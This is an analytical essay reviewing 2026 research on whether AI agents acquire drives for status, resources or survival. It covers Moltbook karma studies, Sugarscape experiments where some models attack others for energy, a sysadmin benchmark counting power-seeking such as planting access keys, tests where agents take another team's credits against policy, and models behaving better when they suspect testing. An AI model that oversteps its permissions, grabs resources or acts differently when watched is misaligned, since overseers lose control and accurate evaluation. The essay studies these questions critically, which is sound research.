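Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment, and vote posts up or down, and each agent earns a score called karma. Moltbook seems a good place to look for signs that language-model agents want standing, because karma resembles the reputation points that programmers work for on Stack Overflow.

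Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents through the forum's first month. They found each agent's best-rated post and calculated the share of its posts that came afterwards. The average share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma and about 35% among those with little. Feng and colleagues treat a share above 50% as a sign that an agent posted more after a success, and they conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

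They compared these shares with the 50% mark and not with a control group, and the mark is slightly wrong. Suppose upvotes make no difference, so that an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. The average share that comes afterwards is then

(n − 1) / 2n

which is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and just under 50% for one with a hundred. The 35% among low-karma agents is therefore about what one would expect from agents that seldom post. The 60% does need an explanation, because under this assumption the average could never exceed 50%.

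Changes on the forum could explain this pattern even if agents don't respond to upvotes. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that the share receiving any comment fell from 90% to 32% around 5 February. If upvotes fell in the same way, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to be an early one, with most of its posts still to come. Moltbook also changed its instructions that day to have agents check the forum every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, which gave them more chances to post.

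Automated token messages could also distort the upvote analysis. About 57% of the posts that Feng and colleagues collected were automated messages for creating units of a digital token, and 356,389 of these appeared on 9 February alone. If an agent wrote a popular introduction in its first week and later spent a day minting tokens, praise would appear to have made it post more. Feng and colleagues do not describe removing these messages from the analysis.

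The same problem affects their finding about personas, the short descriptions of character and interests that agents display. They used software to score how similar posts and personas were in meaning. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their personas after their best-rated post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But agents that stayed for a week drifted from their personas day by day anyway. Posts also bore little resemblance to personas. Only 5.8% passed a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly matched posts and personas would pass.

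Researchers could test whether upvotes affect how agents post by upvoting a random half of some new posts, as Jiang did on Stack Overflow, and then counting what each agent posts next.

### What the checklist explains

Agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, software that runs continuously on a person's computer. Every 30 minutes it makes the agent fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found archived copies of the forum's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes to them. The table shows the clearest cases.

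| Change in the instructions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on new agents' first day | 32.9 actions per new agent | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | 24,055 crypto posts a day there | 4,167 |
| About 1 March: do not post just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: upvote whatever you genuinely enjoy | 4.4% of comments upvoted | 4.8% |

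Agents that posted to win karma would have had no reason to halve their output when the checklist discouraged pointless posts, so much of the earlier posting probably came from the checklist. But the comparisons have no control group, and the data end only days after the March changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues take the last row as a sign that agents act on explicit steps and ignore general advice. An increase of 0.4 percentage points is weak support for that, especially as the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly.

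Votes also carried little information. More than half of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes, and a post's length had almost no relation to its votes. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts. Under the learning rule applied earlier to upvotes, an agent could learn little about what to write from a reward so loosely connected to its writing.

It isn't clear that agents could learn from votes. An upvote doesn't change the language model itself, so it can affect an agent's later posts only if the agent reads about it on the forum or in its own notes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers the forum's first 100 days, reports that the agents don't appear to remember their own past. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists Moltbook as a platform whose agents do have memory, but still finds that they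 ignore community feedback. Memory may differ between agents because each owner sets up their own.

The studies are less contradictory than they seem. Feng and colleagues measured what happened after a successful post, while Zerhoudi and colleagues measured what happened after a change of instructions. If a new checklist makes agents post more, and many of them had their best-rated post shortly before it, posting will rise after both events. The instructions would then explain both increases, and the upvotes may have had no effect.

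### Eight months and many owners

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, have the longest record of Moltbook activity, with 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October 2026. They found that, on average, a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas a Reddit post has about ten times as many. The gap appears for authors with low, medium and high karma and for posts of every age. De Marzo and colleagues don't know what causes it.

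This concerns how agents give approval, so it can't show whether they want to receive it. But it makes karma a poorer equivalent of human respect, since agents will discuss a post at length without endorsing it. Their exchanges are also mostly one-way. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers Moltbook to the end of July, finds far more back-and-forth on Reddit than on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that only about 3% of pairs of interacting agents replied to each other in the forum's first 40 days, and cite figures of 22 to 60% for human platforms. Among people, status depends on others knowing who you are, and few agents on Moltbook seem to deal with the same partner twice.

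The number of agents active in a week also fell, from a peak near 124,000 soon after the launch to less than a tenth of that. An agent disappears when its owner switches it off, so the decline is probably better evidence about the owners than about whether karma held the agents' interest.

Human owners complicate every study of Moltbook because the forum had no way to check that an agent was acting on its own. It reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented during the eight months. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li, which concluded that people had started many of the forum's viral episodes.

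Suppose someone who would enjoy owning a famous agent instructs it to "get as much karma as you can". The agent will then chase karma, and no one reading the forum will be able to tell why. This would be a clear case of retargeting, but the drive would belong to the owner. The token messages could likewise reflect an owner's acquisitiveness rather than the agent's, since an owner who hoped the tokens would gain value had an obvious reason to order the agent to pile them up.

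### Energy, death and a treasure

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put. It gains 50 by landing on a food square and dies if it runs out of energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agent no goal.

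An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, alone on the grid, reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps. Moving at every step would use only 400, so the agent had several times what it needed. This seems to meet the first condition, but "need" is hard to define without a task. The published prompt doesn't mention when the run will end, so saving energy was sensible. There was also almost nothing to do except collect food.

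A better comparison comes from a later experiment, which capped the population at 60. Once the population reached the cap, agents could no longer spend energy on offspring. Those running on GPT-4.1-mini then mostly stayed where they were, while those running on GPT-4o kept travelling. So agents on at least one model eased off when more energy had little use. The GPT-4o agents weren't necessarily hoarding, because an agent can explore without wanting more food.

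The most dramatic results came when two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Either could kill the other and take its energy. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and those running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

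These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one when the prompt also said "You are a player in a simulation game". A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, which weakened once the danger was only a game. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the extra sentence as without it. GPT-4o's result could equally mean that its behaviour depends heavily on wording.

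The prompt also steered the agents by telling them they could "attack and kill" others for energy and would die if they had none. Other wordings, such as "attack" alone, gave similar results in preliminary tests, but every version still offered the option to attack. The agents also had to describe their "thoughts and feelings" at each turn, which encourages a model to write like a character in a story.

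In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. When the path crossed poison, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. The prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", so some may have turned back because they expected to die before reaching the treasure. Staying alive is useful for almost any task, as instrumental convergence predicts, so their caution doesn't show that the agents wanted to live for its own sake.

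Masumori and Ikegami trace all this to the training text. People often write about danger, scarcity and competition, and the decisions in those stories reflect instincts that evolution shaped. A model that learns to predict such text would learn the same patterns of choice. This is plausible, and it would explain why a single sentence can change the result, since a model would continue a different opening differently. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, because all eight models had trained on human text. The explanation also bears on the third condition, because a grid where agents starve isn't a new setting for the models if they have absorbed thousands of survival stories.

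None of this involves gathering more than the situation calls for. Two agents with 20 units of energy each and no food are in the most severe shortage possible.

### Making money on instruction

Several tests reward agents for accumulating money or other resources. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its prompt tells it to make money. A high final balance therefore shows skill at an assigned task, and any dishonest or questionable tactics show how far the model will go to complete it. Neither can show that the model likes money, just as a shop manager's sales figures can't show that she is greedy.

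Such a test would be informative if the prompt asked the agent to keep the machine stocked and hold enough money to cover three months' costs. If the agent kept raising prices and building up its balance long after reaching that sum, it would be accumulating more money than its task required.

### Taking more than the job requires

The test in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. The paper defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. Each model administered a Linux computer and worked through ten jobs in a row. One job was to set up secure remote login. An agent that also added its own key, so that it could get back in later, would count as seeking power.

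The researchers ran each of seven models ten times under each of four conditions, with ten jobs per run, for a total of 2,800 jobs. Another language model read the records and flagged 51 of them. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The rates below are corrected for flagging errors.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
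| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Each model did 400 jobs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate amounts to about 22 cases, more than half of the total. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of these to confusion. The model could see the names of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing what the job was from its name. That goes beyond the task, but it looks more like misplaced diligence than an attempt to gain resources.

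The agents rarely acquired resources. A judge that looked only for this behavior gave an average score of 0.87% before any correction. Even that figure is uncertain, because GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 3.7%, but the judge that considered all kinds of power-seeking together rated it among the lowest.

In half of the conditions, the prompt warned the model that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. If agents sought power to protect themselves, this threat should have raised the rate. With the threat alone, the uncorrected rate was 1%, compared with 2% when the prompt contained neither the threat nor a warning against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 did go back and fix earlier failures, and it openly said it did so to reach 70%. Some models also refused an order to abandon their work, but for reasons unrelated to avoiding shutdown. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these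 orders because it thought an outsider was trying to trick it.

The low rates could be undercounts. Human reviewers read only a sample of the 2,749 records that the judge had passed as harmless. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models being tested. It flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt explicitly told a model to seek power, but those cases were blatant. The researchers also tuned it to ignore some unnecessary use of administrator privileges, which they considered standard practice.

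Job length may also affect power-seeking. It occurred in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Confusion could explain part of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro made up more of its instructions as it struggled. No job lasted more than 25 turns, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do over several weeks. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that handled a thousand jobs a day would seek power in about ten of them.

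### Breaking a rule to finish the job

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) asked the narrower question of whether an agent will break a rule when that helps it complete its task. In one of their seven tasks, an agent had to keep a service running although its team's budget was too small. It could ask for more money through the official process, or take credits from another team without permission. In other tasks, the agent could use someone else's account or disable a control that would shut the machine down.

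Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. They took the shortcut in 86 attempts (5.1%). The counts in the table are calculated from the reported differences between conditions.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
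| The same, but with a vague rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and talk of the agent's existence | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most relevant row is the one where the shortcut was allowed but useless. As with the spare keys in Keys and Chests, the agent could take something at no risk but had no use for it. The language models took the shortcut only once in 210 attempts. An agent that wanted credits or computing power for their own sake should have taken it far more often. But only some of the tasks involve acquiring anything, so the evidence about resources comes from fewer than 210 attempts.

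When models did take resources, they seem to have done so to complete the task. GLM-5.1, one of the ten models, was still 500 credits short after making the permitted savings, so it broke the rule and moved exactly 500 from another team's budget. Facing the same shortage, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. In most of the cases the researchers audited, the agent had tried the official route first.

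Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of attempts and accounted for two thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 attempts each. In a follow-up where the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy or gave the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck.

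### When the model suspects a test

All these laboratory rates could be too low if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the 1,680 transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test and found 11 clear cases. In ten of them the agent didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test."

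Eleven cases are too few to change the overall rate much, but the search could find only suspicions that the models put into words, and some companies encrypt part of their models' reasoning. Azarm and colleagues made their computer resemble a real workplace and read the transcripts for the same signs, but they don't report how many they found. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same jobs on a company's real systems, with safeguards, and comparing the rates. If a model took extra access there but not in the laboratory, that would be a clear sign that the tests had missed something.

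## How far does the human case carry over to AI?

In laboratory tests, language-model agents have rarely taken resources they had no use for. The human case is one reason to suspect that future systems might behave differently. People's wish for standing formed in small groups and later attached to follower counts and credit cards. An AI system might likewise learn to gather resources in training and then gather whatever looks like a resource elsewhere. The inference has four steps:

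1. Gathering resources, such as money, computing power or access to other machines, pays off in many of the tasks a system trains on.
2. A system with limited time can't work out afresh whether each resource will help, so it learns a habit of gathering.
3. The habit has a broad trigger, because nothing in training required a narrow one.
4. In an unfamiliar environment, the habit attaches to whatever resembles a resource, whether or not it is any use there.

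The human evidence is strongest for status, but this inference is about resources, and it is doubtful that people inherited a drive to accumulate things at all. Each step of the inference therefore needs evidence from AI systems themselves.

### Does gathering pay in training?

The first step resembles instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means suit many goals. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises their theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Roughly, the theorem relates the options each choice leaves open to the number of ways of assigning rewards that would make that choice the best one.

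Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in any of nine states, and each of the ten states is randomly assigned a different reward. The highest reward will be in the room in nine out of ten cases, and in those cases an agent that plans perfectly and far enough ahead will avoid shutdown, even though nobody rewarded it for staying switched on.

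In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed region of many states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 81 states and the room still has nine, the highest of the 90 rewards lands in Dreamland 90% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that reasoning is sound, designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states doesn't determine what it does, and so is no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown either.

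Thorstad also points out that agents act on the values they have, not on ones they might have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could possibly have had those numbers swapped, but that was never likely.

The theorem therefore can't show whether gathering helps in the tasks that companies actually use for training. It obviously would in a simulated business. In a coding task that supplies every file and tool the agent needs, gathering more would only waste time. But a habit of gathering can form even where it brings no extra reward, as long as it rarely reduces reward by much. In Keys and Chests, collecting every key first reduced an agent's reward by only about 1% in ordinary levels. The first step is more plausible as the weaker claim that gathering seldom does much harm during training.

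### When is a habit cheaper than checking?

The second step depends on how much it costs to find out whether something is useful. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an agent keeps coming across items, and a share p of them are useful. Taking a useless item wastes c, and checking an item before taking it costs d. An agent that takes everything wastes (1 − p) × c per item on average, while one that checks everything pays d. Both end up with all the useful items, so the habit is better when

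(1 − p) × c < d

With c = 2 and d = 1, the habit wins when p is above 0.5.

| Share of items that are useful (p) | Average cost per item of taking everything | Cost per item of checking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | Habit |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | Habit |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1 | Checking |

Suppose p was 0.7 in training and drops to 0.3 in a new environment. The habit now leaves the agent 0.4 worse off per item than checking would. An agent that never checks does not learn this, because it never finds out which items were useless. Even if it notices that its rewards have fallen, it can't tell whether the habit caused the drop.

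Occasional checks would reveal the problem with little loss. An agent that checks one item in twenty loses 0.05 per item on average. After 400 items it has checked 20 and found about 6 useful ones, while its training would have led it to expect 14. People seem to do something similar, since participants in one of the overearning studies appeared to learn from having earned too much before. So the second step requires a learner that forms the habit and stops testing it.

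More capable systems should need such habits less. If better reasoning cuts the effort of checking an item from 1 to 0.1, the habit does better than checking only when more than 95% of items are useful. But a habit that formed early in training, when checking still took a lot of effort, could survive. When 90% of items are useful (p = 0.9), the habit would lose 0.2 per item and checking would lose 0.1. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score might never remove a habit that lowers the score so little.

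A drive to acquire things would make an agent go looking for them, not just take whatever it comes across. The Keys and Chests agent went out of its way for keys, so training can produce something closer to a drive, at least in a small network.

### How broad would the trigger be?

Hanson's argument about water that smells right but feels wrong applies to the third step. Training can't distinguish between two rules that lead to the same behaviour in every training task, so an agent may learn a broad rule where its designers wanted a narrow one. Pope (2023) writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that training a model to take an action in one circumstance mainly makes it more likely to take similar actions in similar circumstances, which is a related reason to expect some spreading.

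It is hard to know what an AI will treat as similar to the things it learned to pursue. Brown and Young's agents gave more weight to an object's shape than its colour, while an earlier agent had gone for the object with the right colour. Language models also learn from text what a resource is, so a model could recognise a new digital token as a kind of money from a one-line description, much as someone who understands what an upvote means can enjoy getting one. Anything the model understands to be a resource could then trigger its drive.

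However, a model that has this concept can also identify when a resource is worthless. Thorstad described the key-hoarding strategy to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it rejected the strategy as inefficient because the game rewards opened chests. He expects systems to make a narrower range of such mistakes as they become more capable and train in more varied environments.

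This is a reasonable expectation, but his conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence for it. A model could answer a question about hoarding correctly and still hoard, since a habit can persist in someone who knows better. For example, the people who earned more than ten chocolates knew from the start that they couldn't take any home. Watching what the model does over a long task would be a better test.

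The last step, attachment to something new, has the least evidence. The game-playing agents that hoarded encountered only familiar objects, and those that encountered new objects could choose one but not accumulate any. Language models given a permitted but useless shortcut almost never took it. A learned habit could also stay inactive if nothing in the new environment triggers it, or be overridden by other things the system has learned, such as following instructions.

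### Is evolution a good model for training?

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares treats human history as a warning about AI. He predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, as humans did and chimpanzees did not. He expects their alignment, the match between their goals and the ones their developers intended, not to carry over to those domains. He points out that people did not start pursuing genetic fitness once they were clever enough to understand it, and that they invented condoms.

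In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers to imagine a trade in which they die now and their atoms become a being that does everything possible to spread their genes. Someone who cared about fitness for its own sake should find this an excellent offer, but few people would.

Pope thinks evolution is a bad guide to AI because natural selection and training shape different things. Selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for a lifetime, whereas training changes the network itself. Assuming two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Most of what a brain learns is lost at death, and on Pope's account, human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would still advance about 100,000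 times faster than selection. He argues that AI developers can't make a similar gain because AI training has no comparable loss of learning to prevent, although he thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly for other reasons.

His most important point for the question of drives is that ancestral and modern people are like two separate training runs. A teenager who cares about her follower count has a brain that learned from birth in a world with social media, not one that developed among foragers and was then moved to a city. The equivalent for AI would be a company training a new model on new tasks with the old reward, rather than releasing a finished model into an unfamiliar setting.

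Adults take up new targets too, as the bank customers did when they paid for the look of a platinum card. But those customers were still learning, and their brains were still producing rewards. With a language model, the company usually calculates rewards only during training, and the network stops changing afterwards. Byrnes's explanation of human retargeting, in which a fixed reward keeps teaching a general learner, therefore doesn't apply to such a model. The habits and preferences it acquired in training can misfire on a new object, as a mayfly's do on a road, but it can't grow fonder of a new kind of score over the months as a person can. A system that kept learning from rewards after its release would be much closer to the human case.

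Pope's objection doesn't remove the worry. The agents that hoarded keys had no genome, since training shaped their networks directly, and they still learned the wrong goal. So developers have evidence that doesn't depend on an analogy with evolution that this can happen.

### Did human evolution go wrong at all?

Others accept the comparison with evolution but think Soares misreads it. One argument is that selection never had fitness as a fixed target, but favoured different traits as circumstances changed. When soot blackened English trees it favoured dark peppered moths, and when the air cleared it favoured pale ones. Among people it favoured those who wanted food, sex, children and status, and people mostly still pursue these things. Tyre's argument about status supports the same view. If traits that selection favoured have lasted this well, an AI system that developers train steadily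 towards one goal might keep that goal even better.

This is a fair reading of the human record, but a lasting drive is reassuring only if it was the right one to begin with. If designers want an agent to open chests and it learns to want keys instead, it does more harm if that desire is robust. A drive also has to last in a new environment before it can attach to a new target there.

Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly broke the link between what brains want and what spreads genes, we might expect to find ruins left by clever species that died out because they stopped reproducing, but nobody has found any. Many individuals have no children, but Cannell thinks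 this is irrelevant as long as the species thrives.

Readers objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which isn't the same as raising the total. Suppose that in a population of 100, everyone has 2 offspring, just enough to keep numbers steady. A new gene gives each carrier 0.2 more, but every carrier lowers everyone's number by 0.01. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until all 100 have it. Each then has 2 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2 offspring, and the population shrinks by 40% a generation. The gene has failed by Cannell's measure even though it has succeeded by the relative one.

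One reader added that people with the most freedom to choose how many children they have tend to have fewer, which suggests that they abandon evolution's goal as soon as they can. This is less convincing given the Swedish and Dutch records, which show that people with higher incomes now have more children.

Even if Cannell is right about humans, his standard suits a species better than it suits software. Billions of people differ from one another, so the failures of some matter little to the total, but thousands of copies of a single model would share the same tendencies and could all fail in the same environment at once.

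*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an opinion piece from Human Progress, compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems to keep and select for friendliness and obedience. A breeder who rewards friendliness may get animals that beg, and the article describes ChatGPT as obsequious. If this kind of selection gives AI systems anything like a human drive, it may be closer to a wish for approval than to a desire for possessions.

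Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compares Soares's prediction with the opposite claim, that alignment carries over further than ability does. He tries to reconcile them partly by asking how much autonomy and supervision each side assumes. Someone who expects people to keep correcting a system has less reason to fear that an old habit will persist in a new setting. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

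### Usefulness doesn't settle what an agent does

People sometimes argue for the danger without relying on the human analogy. Resources are useful for ambitious projects, so successful plans will tend to involve taking them, whatever the AI system is like. Rob Bensinger made a version of this argument in 2023. He imagined picking a random plan from all those that would achieve some extraordinary technical feat, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, and predicted that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

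Turner, whose theorem Thorstad criticises, rejects this reasoning in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). By "psychology" he means anything that affects how a system chooses its next action, not necessarily feelings. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals would give an agent reason to take similar actions. What he calls "success-conditioned convergence" is the claim that most plans that achieve a difficult goal are dangerous. Both depend on psychology, because they need assumptions about which goals the agent is likely to have or how it chooses among plans.

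Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve a goal and 990 of them are dangerous. An agent that picks one at random will choose a dangerous plan 99% of the time. An agent that has the same plans but discards the dangerous ones before choosing will pick from the other ten.

The best safe plan may still be less likely to succeed than the best dangerous one, a gap Turner calls the alignment tax. If the dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the safe one 70%, the tax is 20 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the agent's environment, but the agent's psychology determines whether it accepts the lower odds. If no safe plan exists, psychology hardly matters, because any attempt to succeed is dangerous.

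One reader thought this proved too little. If two containers of gas are joined by an open door, someone who closes it will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements look like that. A machine that tracked every particle could do it in principle, but the count of arrangements is still a good explanation for why ordinary people fail. Similarly, a count of plans might explain why ordinary attempts to build AI go badly. Turner concedes that psychology matters more for some tasks than for others, and that training a system hard for success may by default make it choose dangerous plans. Neither claims to know whether real systems choose plans in a way that is close to random.

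Turner's point means that, for a resource drive, we can't infer the second and third steps from the usefulness of resources. These steps are claims about what training puts into a system, and only experiments on trained systems can test them.

### A different meaning of "retargetable"

Turner's argument builds on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, a 2022 paper he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli. In the paper, a decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing the goal it receives would make it aim at a different outcome. This differs from the retargeting seen with follower counts, where a drive attaches to something new.

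A car's navigation system is a simple example of something retargetable, because it plans a new route when the driver enters a different town. If nine out of ten towns lie across a river, the route to most of them will cross the bridge, even though nothing in the system favors bridges. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems describe this kind of tendency, but toward power rather than bridges.

A mayfly's attraction to polarised light has attached to roads, even though nobody can give the mayfly a new goal. Language models plainly can be given new goals, since they follow one instruction and then another, but being retargetable in this way isn't evidence that a system has a drive that could attach to new things.

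### How much would such a system take?

Suppose all four steps hold and an AI system gathers resources it doesn't need. Whether this amounts to a catastrophe or a nuisance is a further question. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
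- *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the first claim doesn't establish the second. Nor does the second establish the third, since most people pursue money but hardly any try to rule the world. He argues that the leading defences of the third claim, including Turner and colleagues' theorem, don't establish it.

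A learned drive would avoid part of this criticism. An agent that gathers resources out of habit needs no reason to think they will help, so the argument wouldn't have to get from the first claim to the second. The question of degree would remain. Thorstad notes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and nobody would fear it. A catastrophe would require a system that either gave far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people or valued something else so highly that enough of it could outweigh that harm.

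Whether an AI's drive to gather things could outweigh the harm of disempowering people depends partly on whether the drive has a limit. Suppose a system puts that harm at 1,000,000 units. If every item it gathers is worth 1 unit, two million items would outweigh the harm. If each item is worth half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Human drives seem to weaken with success, at least for a time, as they did for chess players who had just set a record. It isn't known whether a habit from training would weaken in the same way, and the agent in Keys and Chests kept collecting keys until it had them all.

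Human restraint is also less reassuring than Thorstad's example implies. People limit one another, as foragers do when they form coalitions against a would-be ruler, but a few exceptionally ambitious people have still done enormous harm. If a company releases a model with an unusually strong drive to acquire resources, every copy will have that drive.

### Human habits learned from text

Models could also pick up people's concern with rank, savings and survival from the human writing they train on, even if no training task rewards gathering. Masumori and Ikegami explained their agents' attacks on one another this way. Pope similarly thinks most current models get their values and goal-directed behaviour much more from their training data than from their design.

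If this is right, people's evolutionary past matters to AI as a cause as well as an analogy. Learning from human writing is closer to culture than to genetic inheritance. In Pope's comparison, culture works by giving each generation better training data than the last. A young person who learns from older people which jeans to admire doesn't have to find that target herself.

A model may not acquire a drive from text, however. Its training text includes both misers and monks, and it can write convincingly as either. It may have learned a large range of characters, with the prompt and later training determining which one appears. If so, a model could pursue a high score as if it wanted status when the setting reads like a story about rivals, but show no interest in the same score in a spreadsheet.

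A drive learned from text would probably attach most easily to things people already care about. A model that had absorbed people's concern with followers might respond to anything called "followers", but not particularly to a new score called "index 7". People also come to care about a new score through the approval it brings, whereas a model that only reads about the score must rely on its description.

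Pope sees a greater risk in systems that choose or write the data for their own further training, because feedback loops could move them away from human values, though he still thinks the risk is manageable. He doesn't discuss status in particular, but status-seeking patterns might strengthen or disappear over several rounds of such training.

### What each account predicts

An agent that gathers something useless could be acting on a habit or following a misleading prompt. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate such explanations by changing one feature of a situation at a time. For example, a model that interferes with its own shutdown may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have written a scenario that could push it into almost any behavior. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same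 helps show which explanation is right.

One study varied 12 features in 11 simulated workplaces and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning that they should matter if instrumental convergence holds. These included whether the model faced replacement and whether breaking the rules would achieve anything. The other six included irrelevant filler and instructions to act independently. The two sets explained the models' unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. Overall, the strategic features did not influence more capable models more strongly, though these models did tend to react more to a conflict between their goals and people's.

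These results don't fit the idea that models simply calculate what would be useful, or that they only react to wording. But most of the misbehaviour was something other than acquisitiveness, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI system. It was also so rare at first that the researchers had to alter the scenarios to get enough of it. A similar experiment in which models could accumulate something would test acquisitiveness more directly.

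The table lists each account's predictions about an agent in an unfamiliar environment. The last column is based on Thorstad's expectation that capable systems with varied training will make fewer mistakes about their goals.

| Situation | Learned habit with a broad trigger | Calculation of what is useful | Human patterns from text | Varied training corrects the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An item looks like a resource but has no use | Gathers it | Ignores it | Gathers it if the setting reads like a story of scarcity or rivalry | Ignores it |
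| An item is useful but resembles nothing from training | Ignores it | Gathers it | Depends on how the prompt describes it | Gathers what the task needs |
| An item is useful but forbidden | Takes it if the habit is stronger than the rule | Takes it unless the likely penalty is too high | Depends on the character the prompt suggests | Leaves it |
| The same item has a new, neutral name | Little change, unless the name was the trigger | No change once the agent knows what it does | Large change | No change |
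| The agent already has more than enough | Keeps gathering | Stops, unless more could help later | Depends on whether the character is greedy | Stops |
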